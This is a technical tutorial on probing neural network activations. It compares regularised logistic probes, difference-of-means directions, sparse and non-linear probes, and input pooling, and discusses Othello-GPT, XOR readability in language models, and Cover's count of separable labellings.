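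Adding even a weak L2 penalty to logistic regression and running the fit to convergence avoids these problems. The penalised loss has exactly one minimum, so every optimiser that converges finds the same weights.

### The best classifier need not point along the concept

An example with two units shows how the penalty changes the direction. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, n is noise with mean 0 and variance 1 that does not depend on y, and the activations are

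$$h = (y + n,\; n)$$

The concept affects only the first unit. Changing y from −1 to +1 moves the activations by (2, 0), so the concept direction is (1, 0), which is also the direction of the difference of means. The second unit outputs only the noise that is added to the first. Subtracting the second unit from the first leaves exactly y, so the weights (1, −1) classify every example correctly.

The ridge formula gives all the cases between these two. The first unit has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Only the first unit covaries with the label, so c = (1, 0) and

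$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 2+\lambda & 1 \\ 1 & 1+\lambda \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{(2+\lambda)(1+\lambda)-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1+\lambda \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fraction in front only affects the length, so the direction is (1 + λ, −1). The score along it is (1 + λ)y + λn. If the noise is Gaussian, the probe's accuracy is Φ((1 + λ)/λ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

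| Penalty λ | Direction | Accuracy | Angle to the concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | (1, −1) | 100% | 45° |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 97.7% | 27° |
| 10 | (11, −1) | 86.4% | 5° |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 0° |

The most accurate probe has the direction furthest from the concept's direction. A researcher who read its weights as a description of the layer would conclude that the second unit signals the absence of the concept, even though that unit alone carries no information about the concept.

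The direction (1, −1) is clearly better for detecting the concept, but (1, 0) is the right choice for adding it to the activations, because the activations move in that direction when the concept appears. Without a penalty, the ridge formula becomes Σw = c, so multiplying the fitted weights w by the activations' covariance matrix Σ gives the difference-of-means direction. Here, Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0).

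### Distractor directions in image classifiers

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, studied this effect in real networks. They call anything in the activations unrelated to the concept a distractor. To avoid distractors, they reverse the regression, predicting each unit's activation from the label. With two classes, the solution is the difference between the class means, which they call a pattern-based CAV.

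They also proved a more general version of the two-unit result. Each unit has independent noise of variance σ², and both share a further noise source of variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). For a fixed weight on the concept's unit, the weight on the other unit that makes the scores least noisy is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}$$

With τ = 45° and no independent noise, this ratio is −1, as in the two-unit example. It shrinks to −0.5 when σ² is 0.5 and to −0.09 when σ² is 5, because the second unit then adds more noise than it removes. Both logistic regression and the SVM favour the less noisy scores.

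In their second proof, Pahde and colleagues show that if one unit's activations become γ times larger, unpenalised logistic regression divides that unit's weight by γ, while the difference of means multiplies it by γ. The logistic regression weight has to shrink to keep the score unchanged. Pahde and colleagues treat this as a fault of classifier weights, but the fault lies in using the weights as a direction in which to move the activations.

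They needed pairs of images that differed only in whether the concept was present. They stamped a date onto 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a set of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. In FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, they gave each of the 10 classes one defining part, such as a yellow beak. The true concept direction for an image was its activations with the concept minus its activations without it. On all three datasets, at all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

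The first of these results follows partly from the measure itself, because the true direction, averaged over image pairs, is also a difference of means, with a perfectly matched negative for every positive. Tests that used the direction to correct a network give more convincing evidence. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that used the date stamp or the brightness as a shortcut, then fine-tuned them with an extra loss that penalised sensitivity along the fitted direction. If the direction is right, the network should stop relying on the shortcut. The table gives VGG16's accuracy on clean test images and on test images that all contain the shortcut.

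| Direction penalised | Date stamp: clean | Date stamp: all images | Brightness: clean | Brightness: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Least squares with L1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Ridge regression | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SVM | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

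On the stamped images, the difference of means recovered most of the accuracy VGG16 had lost, while the classifiers recovered little. It beat the best classifier direction by 32 points on VGG16, but by only 5 on EfficientNet-B0, 2 on ResNet-50 and 1 on a vision transformer. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the skin photographs, all methods came within a few points of each other.

In Pahde and colleagues' FunnyBirds experiments, a classifier's high accuracy did not guarantee a useful direction. The networks had to use each class's defining part, because everything else about the birds was random. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference-of-means direction got the highest possible score on a standard sensitivity test. Classifier directions scored lower, even though the researchers had tuned the classifiers' settings on a validation set and most of the classifiers were more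 than 90% accurate on held-out images.

These advantages depend on the noise being independent of the label, an assumption stated in the proofs. The road behind a car is not independent of the car, and the difference of means includes the road in full. A classifier can learn to subtract the road if some training images show cars without roads. The difference of means is therefore a sensible choice for interventions when the negatives are well matched, but it does little to correct for badly chosen ones. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend ordinary classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present.

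### L1 and k-sparse probes

An L1 penalty replaces ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute weights. One weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1 both have an L2 penalty of 1, but their L1 penalties are 1 and 10. L1 therefore favours probes that use few units, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. The resulting probe is easy to inspect, which is one reason to use L1 for chess concepts in a network like AlphaZero. A k-sparse probe sets a hard limit of k non-zero weights.

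Both methods assume that the concept sits on few units. Suppose instead that it is spread thinly over 1,000 units, each of which outputs 0.1y plus its own independent noise of variance 1. The best probe on k of these units adds them up and has an accuracy of Φ(0.1√k):

| Units used, k | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |

Plotting accuracy against k, the number of units the probe uses, is more informative than testing only a few values. A researcher who tried only k = 1 and k = 10 could conclude that the layer barely represents the concept, even when a probe on the whole layer is almost perfect. If the curve levels off after a few units, those units are enough to predict the concept. If it is still rising at k = 100, the concept is spread across many units.

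Finding the best k units is also difficult. A layer of 512 units has about 22 million sets of three, so researchers usually rank the units individually and keep the top k. This can miss units that help only in combination. In the two-unit example, the second unit has the same mean for both labels and would rank last, but adding it raises accuracy from 84% to 100%.

L1 does not reliably find the units that the concept affects, either. In the two-unit example, an L1 penalty with λ between 2/3 and 2 gives exactly the concept direction, (1, 0). But if the activations are (y, y + 2n), which is the same example after a rotation by 45° and a change of scale, the concept moves both units equally and its direction is (1, 1). An L1 probe then puts all its weight on the first unit, however weak the penalty, because that unit has no noise. An L2 probe depends much less on how the concept lines up with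 the units, because if the activations rotate, its weights rotate with them and its predictions stay the same.

### The penalties as prior beliefs

In Bayesian terms, a penalty expresses a belief about the weights before seeing the data. Logistic regression assigns probability σ(mᵢ) to the correct label of example i. Multiplying these probabilities by a prior over the weights gives the posterior, up to a constant. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

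$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2} + \text{constant}$$

The L2-penalised fit is therefore the most probable set of weights under this prior, with λ = 1/(2nτ²) when the loss is an average. An L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero and heavier tails reflect the belief that most weights are close to zero and a few are large. If this prior has scale t, then λ = 1/(nt).

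Both formulas contain n, so when the loss is averaged, the same λ represents a stronger prior belief if there are more examples. Software differs in whether it averages or sums the losses. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sums them and takes C, the inverse of the penalty strength, as its parameter. For an L2 penalty, C equals τ².

The prior can also be used to check whether a default setting is reasonable. Scikit-learn's default of C = 1 gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 1. In a layer of 2,048 units, each scaled to variance 1, the scores then have a prior standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. Since σ(5) is above 0.99, the probe would be almost certain about nearly every input under this prior. A standard deviation of 3 for the scores is more plausible, and it corresponds to C = 9/2,048, or about 0.004. This is a rough starting point, but it is a reason to search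 well below the default.

### Choosing the strength and reporting a sweep

Researchers usually choose λ by validation. They first divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation in the training set, so that the penalty does not favour units with large activations. They then fit the probe at values of λ that increase by a constant factor, such as 10, and compare the fits on the selection set. If the best value lies at either end of the range, the range was too narrow. With few examples, cross-validation makes better use of the data, because each part serves once as the selection set. Researchers do not use the test set until λ is fixed.

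Cross-entropy is often a better criterion than accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary. Small differences in accuracy may also be noise. With 200 selection examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. A common rule is to choose the strongest penalty whose result is within one standard error of the best result.

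Validation finds a good classifier, and in the two-unit example it would choose λ = 0, the setting whose direction is furthest from the concept. This is why a single tuned value isn't enough if the direction matters. A sweep shows for each λ:

- the accuracy on the training set, on held-out random negatives and on held-out hard negatives;
- the number of non-zero weights, for an L1 probe;
- the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the difference of means.

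If accuracy stays the same over a wide range of λ but the probe's direction changes, the data do not determine the direction, and any conclusion drawn from it depends on the penalty. If the best penalty is much stronger with hard negatives than with random ones, the weakly penalised probe may be relying on features that only happen to accompany the concept.

When comparing layers, the researcher should choose λ separately for each one. Layers differ in width and scale, so the same λ can penalise the probe more strongly at one layer than at another. The curve of accuracy against depth would then partly reflect these differences in penalty strength. The researcher should also tune λ for control tasks in the same way as for the concept.

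### How much the direction varies between refits

Wenkmann and Garreau tested their theorem that the variance falls as 1/N, and the results show where adding random negatives stops helping. For each number N of random negatives from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 directions with different random draws and the same positives, then added up the variances of all the weights. They summarised the results with curves of the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that more negatives do not lower. These are the curves for three texture concepts in an early-to-middle stage of ResNet-50:

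| Probe | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

With 10 negatives, the three probes are about equally variable. With 300, the difference of means is nearly stable, but the SVM's variance has fallen by only about a third. The theorem has no variance floor, so the floors probably come from the fitting procedure or from values of N too small for the theorem to apply. The largest N is smaller than the number of channels in this stage of ResNet-50, which is 512.

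On a small network that predicts income from census data, Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the fitting procedure. Changing the random seed made almost no difference. Switching between Adam, a variant of Adam and stochastic gradient descent changed how much the directions varied, but not how that variation declined with N. A stronger L2 penalty reduced the variance, but part of that reduction may occur only because the penalty shrinks the weights, and shorter vectors have smaller variances. Scaling every direction to length 1 first, or comparing cosine similarities, removes this effect.

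Having many negatives also changes how logistic regression uses the positives. As the number of negatives grows with the positives fixed, the bias becomes very negative and the probe assigns every positive a probability near zero. All positives then contribute nearly equally to the gradient, so only their mean affects the fitted weights. A logistic probe with 50 positives and 100,000 negatives can't adjust its boundary to a few unusual positives, such as the only cars without a road. Giving the positives more weight in the loss restores that ability.

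Speed is another reason to use means. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, take the mean activation of the positives minus the mean of all examples, positives and negatives together. If there are n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, this equals

$$\bar h_+ - \frac{n_+\bar h_+ + n_-\bar h_-}{n_+ + n_-} = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\,(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$$

so FastCAV has exactly the direction of a difference-of-means probe. They relate it to Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within each class. The two agree if both classes are Gaussian and their activations vary equally in all directions, without correlations. The two-unit example breaks this condition, because its units share their noise.

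Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the methods on eight image networks, using 60 positives and 60 random negatives per concept. They report that FastCAV was 46 times faster than an SVM on average. These are the accuracies for four of the networks, from a smaller run that included more methods:

| Network | FastCAV | SVM | Fisher | Logistic | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
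| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| RegNetY | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fisher's discriminant would be the best of these if the classes were Gaussian with a known, shared covariance. But the layers had more than 100,000 activations on average, and 120 images are far too few to estimate their covariance. Ignoring the covariance, as FastCAV does, was usually safer. Ridge regression, which uses the covariance but limits its influence, was more accurate than FastCAV on ResNet-50 and RegNetY and less accurate on the other two networks. It was also faster than the SVM. Logistic regression with a sparsity penalty matched ordinary logistic regression to two decimal places on all four networks. Counting the non-zero weights would show whether a few units were enough or the penalty was too weak to matter.

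FastCAV's directions also varied less between refits with different random negatives. Their average cosine similarity was 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the network, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM. But every refit used the same positives, which makes any method look more stable than it is. The size of this effect can be estimated for a difference of means. FastCAV's refits on ResNet-50 had a similarity of 0.82, which would fall to about 0.63 if the positives were also redrawn each time and varied as much as the negatives. Resampling both sets therefore gives a better idea of how far to trust a direction.

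## Linear or non-linear probes

The probes so far only compute a weighted sum. A multilayer probe first passes the activations through one or more hidden layers of its own:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

The choice between a linear and a non-linear probe determines how much computation the probe can do itself. On a layer of 512 units, a linear probe for three classes has 1,536 weights. A non-linear probe with a hidden layer of 128 units has 65,920, and it can combine the activations in ways that the network never does.

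### Exclusive-or with a hidden layer

The first section showed that no linear probe can detect "exactly one unit is on" from two units. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR. If the two units output a and b, the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right, which is 75% when they are equally common. A probe with two hidden units gets all four right by computing ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1):

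| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a means "contains a car" and b means "taken at night". The multilayer probe then has perfect accuracy for "a car by day, or no car at night", but the network stored only the two separate features, and the probe combined them. With enough hidden units and training data, a probe could even learn to recognise cars from raw pixels, and its accuracy would show nothing about the network. Fitting the same probe to meaningless labels, or to the activations of an untrained network, shows roughly how much the probe can do by itself.

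A linear probe can also read XOR if the layer has a third unit that outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, because XOR equals a + b − 2ab. Every true-or-false function of a and b is a weighted sum of a, b and ab plus a constant. Any unit that responds to the combination of a and b therefore makes XOR linearly decodable, even if the network has no unit for XOR itself.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The model has eight layers of width 512 and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square that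 is empty at the start. They trained it only to predict the next move and gave it neither the board nor the rules.

Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded all games starting with one particular move out of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the low error rate. They then tested whether the model's activations encoded the state of the board, using probes that classified each square as black, white or empty.

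The table shows the best accuracy at any layer in their experiments and in a later study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

| Network | Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 73.3% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 74.6% | – |
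| Trained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Trained | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Trained | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 99.6% |

The linear probes for black and white learned little about the colours of the discs, so their scores overstate how well they did. Finding the occupied squares is easy, because they are the four starting squares plus those in the list of moves. On average over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on 47% + 53%/2, or about 73.5%, of squares. The linear probe scored almost exactly this on Li and colleagues' untrained network, and training the network added only six points.

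The non-linear probe reached 98.3% accuracy on the trained network but only 74.6% on the untrained one, so its high accuracy depended on what the network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. The untrained baseline from Nanda and colleagues is less useful because its 37% accuracy is below the 47% that a probe would get by always predicting "empty".

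The problem was that the discs had been labelled "black" and "white". Nanda pointed out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model predicts both players' moves, so "this disc has my colour" may suit it better than "this disc is black". Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", with black as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, slightly more than the non-linear probes had with the old labels.

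A disc is black if it is "mine" and the current player is black, or if it is "yours" and the current player is white. This is XOR with the outputs swapped, so a linear probe can't compute it from ownership and turn, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The network had done the harder computation, tracking which discs had flipped, and the non-linear probe probably combined ownership with turn to get the colour. Separate linear probes for odd and even moves would have revealed this, because within each group "black" always means "mine" or always means "yours". Both probes should succeed, and their directions for "black" should be roughly opposite.

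A linear probe may therefore fail because of the researcher's labels rather than the network. Nanda and colleagues give another example, in which a unit stores the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe on this unit predicts squared distance perfectly but distance only approximately, so whether the representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the researcher chose to predict.

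Nanda and colleagues also used the new directions to edit the network's activations. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations using the non-linear probe's gradient, left an average of 0.12.

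Linear probes also make it easier to trace where a feature comes from. Every component of a transformer, the type of network used in language models, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Unlike a multilayer probe's score, a linear probe's score on this total splits exactly into one contribution per component. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% before the first set of attention heads, the components that copy information between positions in the sequence, to 98.9% after it. These heads' output for a played move pointed almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. The network therefore represents "empty" mostly as the absence of a "played" signal.

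Later work found the same kind of representation in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 study of Othello-GPT, found that linear probes succeeded even on a version with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) added a probe for the square just played and used it with the board probes to check explanations of individual units.

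But the board does not explain all of the model's predictions. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the model may use both the board and simpler rules.

### Exclusive-ors in language models

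A linear probe cannot compute XOR from two separate features, so if it can read an XOR from the activations, the XOR must already be present there in some form. Experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with layers of 5,120 units, suggest that this can happen without the network having a concept for the XOR.

The inputs were true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Half of them contained "not". Within both the negated and the plain statements, half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on the activations at the final full stop could read the speaker and the negation, as expected, but also the XOR of the two, which is true for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. The model has no obvious use for this property, yet probes read the XOR of every pair of features tested with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.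 Subtracting each group's own mean activation from the negated and plain statements made the negation unreadable, but the XOR remained readable, so the probe was not simply reusing the negation direction.

The result is less clear in other models. In a different language model tested on product reviews, probes for the individual features were more than 90% accurate, but probes for their XOR reached only 75%, which a probe can reach without any information about the XOR. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, XOR probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample. It distinguishes the two players' turns, since some of its attention heads attend only to "my" moves or only to "your" moves, and linear probes can read whether each disc is "mine" or "yours". But they cannot read the disc's colour, which is the XOR of whose turn it is and who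 owns the disc.

One possible explanation is that random non-linear processing in a wide layer makes many combinations readable by chance, as can happen in toy networks with random weights. To test this, the experimenter shuffled LLaMA's weights and repeated the probes, and took the results as evidence against it. But shuffling also destroys the general-purpose features that a trained network builds, and the XORs may be a by-product of those features.

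Another explanation is that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. For example, two features may rely on the same attention head, which then copies less of each when both are there. Suppose this adds a small shift of size ε along a separate direction u:

$$h = a\,v_a + b\,v_b + \varepsilon\,ab\,u$$

If the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the weights v_a + v_b − (2/ε)u give a + b − 2ab, which is exactly XOR. A tiny ε is enough if there is little noise. But when ε is 0.1, the probe needs a weight of −20 on u, which a strong L2 penalty would suppress. An XOR probe that works only with very weak regularisation is therefore probably reading a small side effect.

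The model may also compute combinations because they are useful. For example, "first name Michael and last name Jordan" identifies a person, and a probe could add up many such features to recover an XOR. Negation reverses whether a statement is true, so combining "not" with other features would help a model represent truth. Early layers may also compute many combinations before it is clear which ones later layers will need. Usefulness seems a less convincing explanation for the XOR of speaker and negation. In LLaMA's activations, these two features lay along the third and first principal components respectively, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. Such a weak signal fits a side effect better than a concept the model relies on, but no experiment has settled which it is.

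A layer can make only a limited number of XORs readable. N features have 2^N possible XORs if any number of features can take part. A theorem by Forster implies that linear probes can read them all without error only if the layer has at least about 2^(N/2) units. A layer of 5,120 units can therefore do this for at most 24 features. But it has room for many XORs of two features, and 1,000 features already form 499,500 pairs. Nobody would call all of these XORs concepts of the model, so linear decodability doesn't show that the network has singled out a property from the many other combinations of features.

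Readable XORs can also affect a probe for an ordinary concept. Let a and b be +1 or −1, so that their XOR is −ab, and suppose the activations contain a with strength s and the XOR with strength t along perpendicular directions. If b is −1 in every training example, the XOR always equals a, and a difference-of-means probe uses both directions. Its score, up to a constant factor, is

$$\text{when } b=-1:\ (s^2+t^2)\,a, \qquad \text{when } b=+1:\ (s^2-t^2)\,a$$

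If t equals s, the probe fails completely once b changes, even though b never varied in the training data and so could not have been correlated with the label. If t is half of s, the score shrinks by 40% but keeps its sign. In LLaMA, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, which suggests that t was small. Transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. Training on both values of b removes the problem for known features, but no dataset can vary every feature that a language model represents.

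### Regions, bands and circles

Suppose an image classifier distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and their activations lie at the four corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras. A line can separate any one class from the other three, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, because each pair sits at opposite corners (an XOR pattern). In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a similar example to argue that a concept can occupy a region made up of several clusters.

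To find such a region, they compare how densely positives and negatives surround a point h. With n examples of each kind,

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, h_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(h, h_i^-), \qquad \kappa(h,h') = e^{-\gamma\|h-h'\|^2}$$

where κ measures how close two points are and γ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. The concept is likely wherever ρ is positive. In practice, they draw the boundary with an SVM that uses the same κ, so that it only has to store some of the examples.

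Crabbé and van der Schaar compared probes based on these regions with linear probes on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples of each concept. The region probes were more accurate on new examples, especially in the deepest layers. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks encode concepts that are not linearly separable.

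However, the result may be partly due to the probe. The concepts tested follow from the class, such as "contains a loop" for digits. If the network groups its activations by digit, a region probe only has to learn which groups have loops. It could learn an arbitrary set such as 2, 5 and 7 just as well. A linear probe can also do this if the groups are tight and their centres span enough dimensions. If the four animals were at the corners of a tetrahedron instead of a square, a plane could separate any two from the other two. Comparing the probe's accuracy on real concepts and on arbitrary sets of classes would show whether the network represents "loop" as anything more than a list of digits.

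They also measured how well each method's scores matched the share of images in a class that human annotators had marked with the concept. The region score is the share of the class's examples that fall inside the region. The linear score is the share of the class's examples for which a small step along the concept direction raises the predicted probability of the class.

| Dataset | Correlation for regions | Correlation for directions |
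|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The design of this comparison favours the region score, because that score estimates how often the concept occurs in a class, which is what the annotators recorded. The linear score estimates how sensitive the prediction is to the concept, and a prediction may not depend on a concept even when it is present in every image of a class.

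In their medical example, they trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and used linear probes to detect five grades that describe how likely a tumour is to spread. The probes were 90–100% accurate. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so the probes may have been accurate because of information already in the inputs rather than a grading system the network learned. Training probes directly on the inputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

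A concept can also correspond to a band of values along a direction. A small text classifier, built as a puzzle for students, detects eight features of short texts, including whether they mention food or a country. At one hidden layer, a linear probe for "country" had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, while a multilayer probe reached 0.99. The network used the food direction for both features. The sign of the projection onto this direction showed whether a text mentioned food, and texts that mentioned a country had projections close to zero. The square of this projection predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.98. Adding squares and products of a few projections to a linear probe is a good intermediate step before a multilayer probe, because researchers can see which added term improved the accuracy.

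Other concepts need several dimensions at once. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months likewise. If day k, from 0 to 6, lies at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

then a linear probe can identify any single day by cutting off its corner of the circle. It can also detect the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, and a linear regression on the day number explains only 66% of its variance because the numbers jump from 6 back to 0. Seven separate probes for the seven days would all succeed, and a researcher might report seven concept directions without noticing that they all lie in one plane. Predicting the cosine and sine with two linear probes would recover the whole circle. As with Othello-GPT, the solution is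 to change the labels, not to use a more powerful probe.

### Which activations go in

On a convolutional layer, a flattened probe has a separate weight for every channel and grid position. For 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, this comes to 100,352 weights. A pooled probe first adds up or averages each channel over the grid, leaving 2,048 numbers. If every position in channel c shares the weight α_c, then

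$$\sum_{c,h,w} \alpha_c\, z_{c,h,w} = \sum_c \alpha_c \sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}$$

so a linear probe on summed activations is a flattened probe whose weights don't depend on position. It can't learn that a car counts only on the left of the image, and it doesn't need examples of cars in every position.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared linear and non-linear probes on ResNet-50, using the alignment measures from the section on examples and negatives. In each cell, the first number is for flattened activations and the second for pooled ones.

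| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 → 0.848 | 0.551 → 0.571 | 0.161 → 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 → 0.823 | 0.535 → 0.539 | 0.143 → 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 → 0.728 | 0.590 → 0.607 | 0.231 → 0.225 |

Pooling improved nearly every result, and only the segmentation probe's own score fell slightly. It also made "building" probes less likely to rely on the upper corners of the image. But the standard probe remained close to chance on new backgrounds. Pooling prevents the probe from weighting locations differently, but it still combines activations from the road with those from the car. Some information about position also remains, because convolutional networks can detect the edges of an image and store that information in their channels.

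Averaging makes the score depend on an object's size. If a channel outputs 10 wherever there is a car and 0 elsewhere, a car that covers 2 of 49 positions gives an average of 0.4, and one that covers 20 gives 4.1. Taking the maximum gives 10 for both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect maximum pooling to help with objects of different sizes but did not test it. Maximum pooling is non-linear, so the probe does slightly more of the computation itself, and a single stray activation can change the result. Flattening is better for concepts that depend on position. In a chess network, for example, pooling over the board would discard most of the information about which square the king is on.

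Probing a language model involves a similar choice, because each layer outputs one vector per token (a word or part of a word). In models like GPT, unlike BERT, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations at "Chicago" can't encode whether the rest of a statement about Chicago is true, so a probe for truth should read the last token, as in the LLaMA experiments.

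Training a probe on all tokens gives many more examples, but each token needs a label that is correct at that point. This works for Othello-GPT because a program can compute the board after every move. If a researcher instead gives every token the label of the whole text, tokens before the concept appears will be mislabeled. Tokens from the same text are related, so they should all go in the same split of the data.

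Averaging over tokens avoids choosing one, but it dilutes brief signals. If a concept shifts the activations of one token by 1, it shifts the average by 0.1 in a text of ten tokens and by 0.01 in a text of a hundred. With averaging, positive and negative examples should have similar lengths, or the probe may partly measure length. For a concept tied to a particular word, such as its part of speech, it is natural to use the activation at that word. If the tokeniser splits the word into pieces, only the activation at the last piece can depend on the whole word in a model like GPT.

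## Controls with meaningless labels and untrained networks

A probe can score well because the layer represents the concept, because the probe has enough weights to memorise its examples, or because the concept was already easy to read from the input. Researchers tell these explanations apart by repeating the experiment with meaningless labels, an untrained network, the raw input or a random direction.

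### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

N examples have 2^N possible labellings into two classes. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many of them a hyperplane can separate. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number for hyperplanes through the origin is

$$L(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

General position means that any d or fewer of the points are linearly independent, which is practically certain if their coordinates are random and continuous. A bias lets the hyperplane move away from the origin. It has the same effect as an extra unit that always outputs 1, so a probe with a bias on d units can separate L(N, d + 1) labellings. For the four corners of a square, it can separate L(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, all except exclusive-or and its opposite.

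The proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines. Take a separable labelling of N points and add a new point. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both of its labels are possible. Otherwise only one is. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the labellings that allow both labels number L(N, d − 1). Therefore

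$$L(N+1,d) = L(N,d) + L(N,d-1)$$

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and together with L(1, d) = 2 it gives the formula.

Dividing by 2^N gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The fraction is 1 when N is at most d. It is one half when N = 2d, because heads and tails are equally likely to be in the minority in 2d − 1 tosses. In wide layers, the fraction drops steeply around N = 2d. With 999 units and a bias (d = 1,000), nearly all labellings of 1,800 examples are separable, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 examples is.

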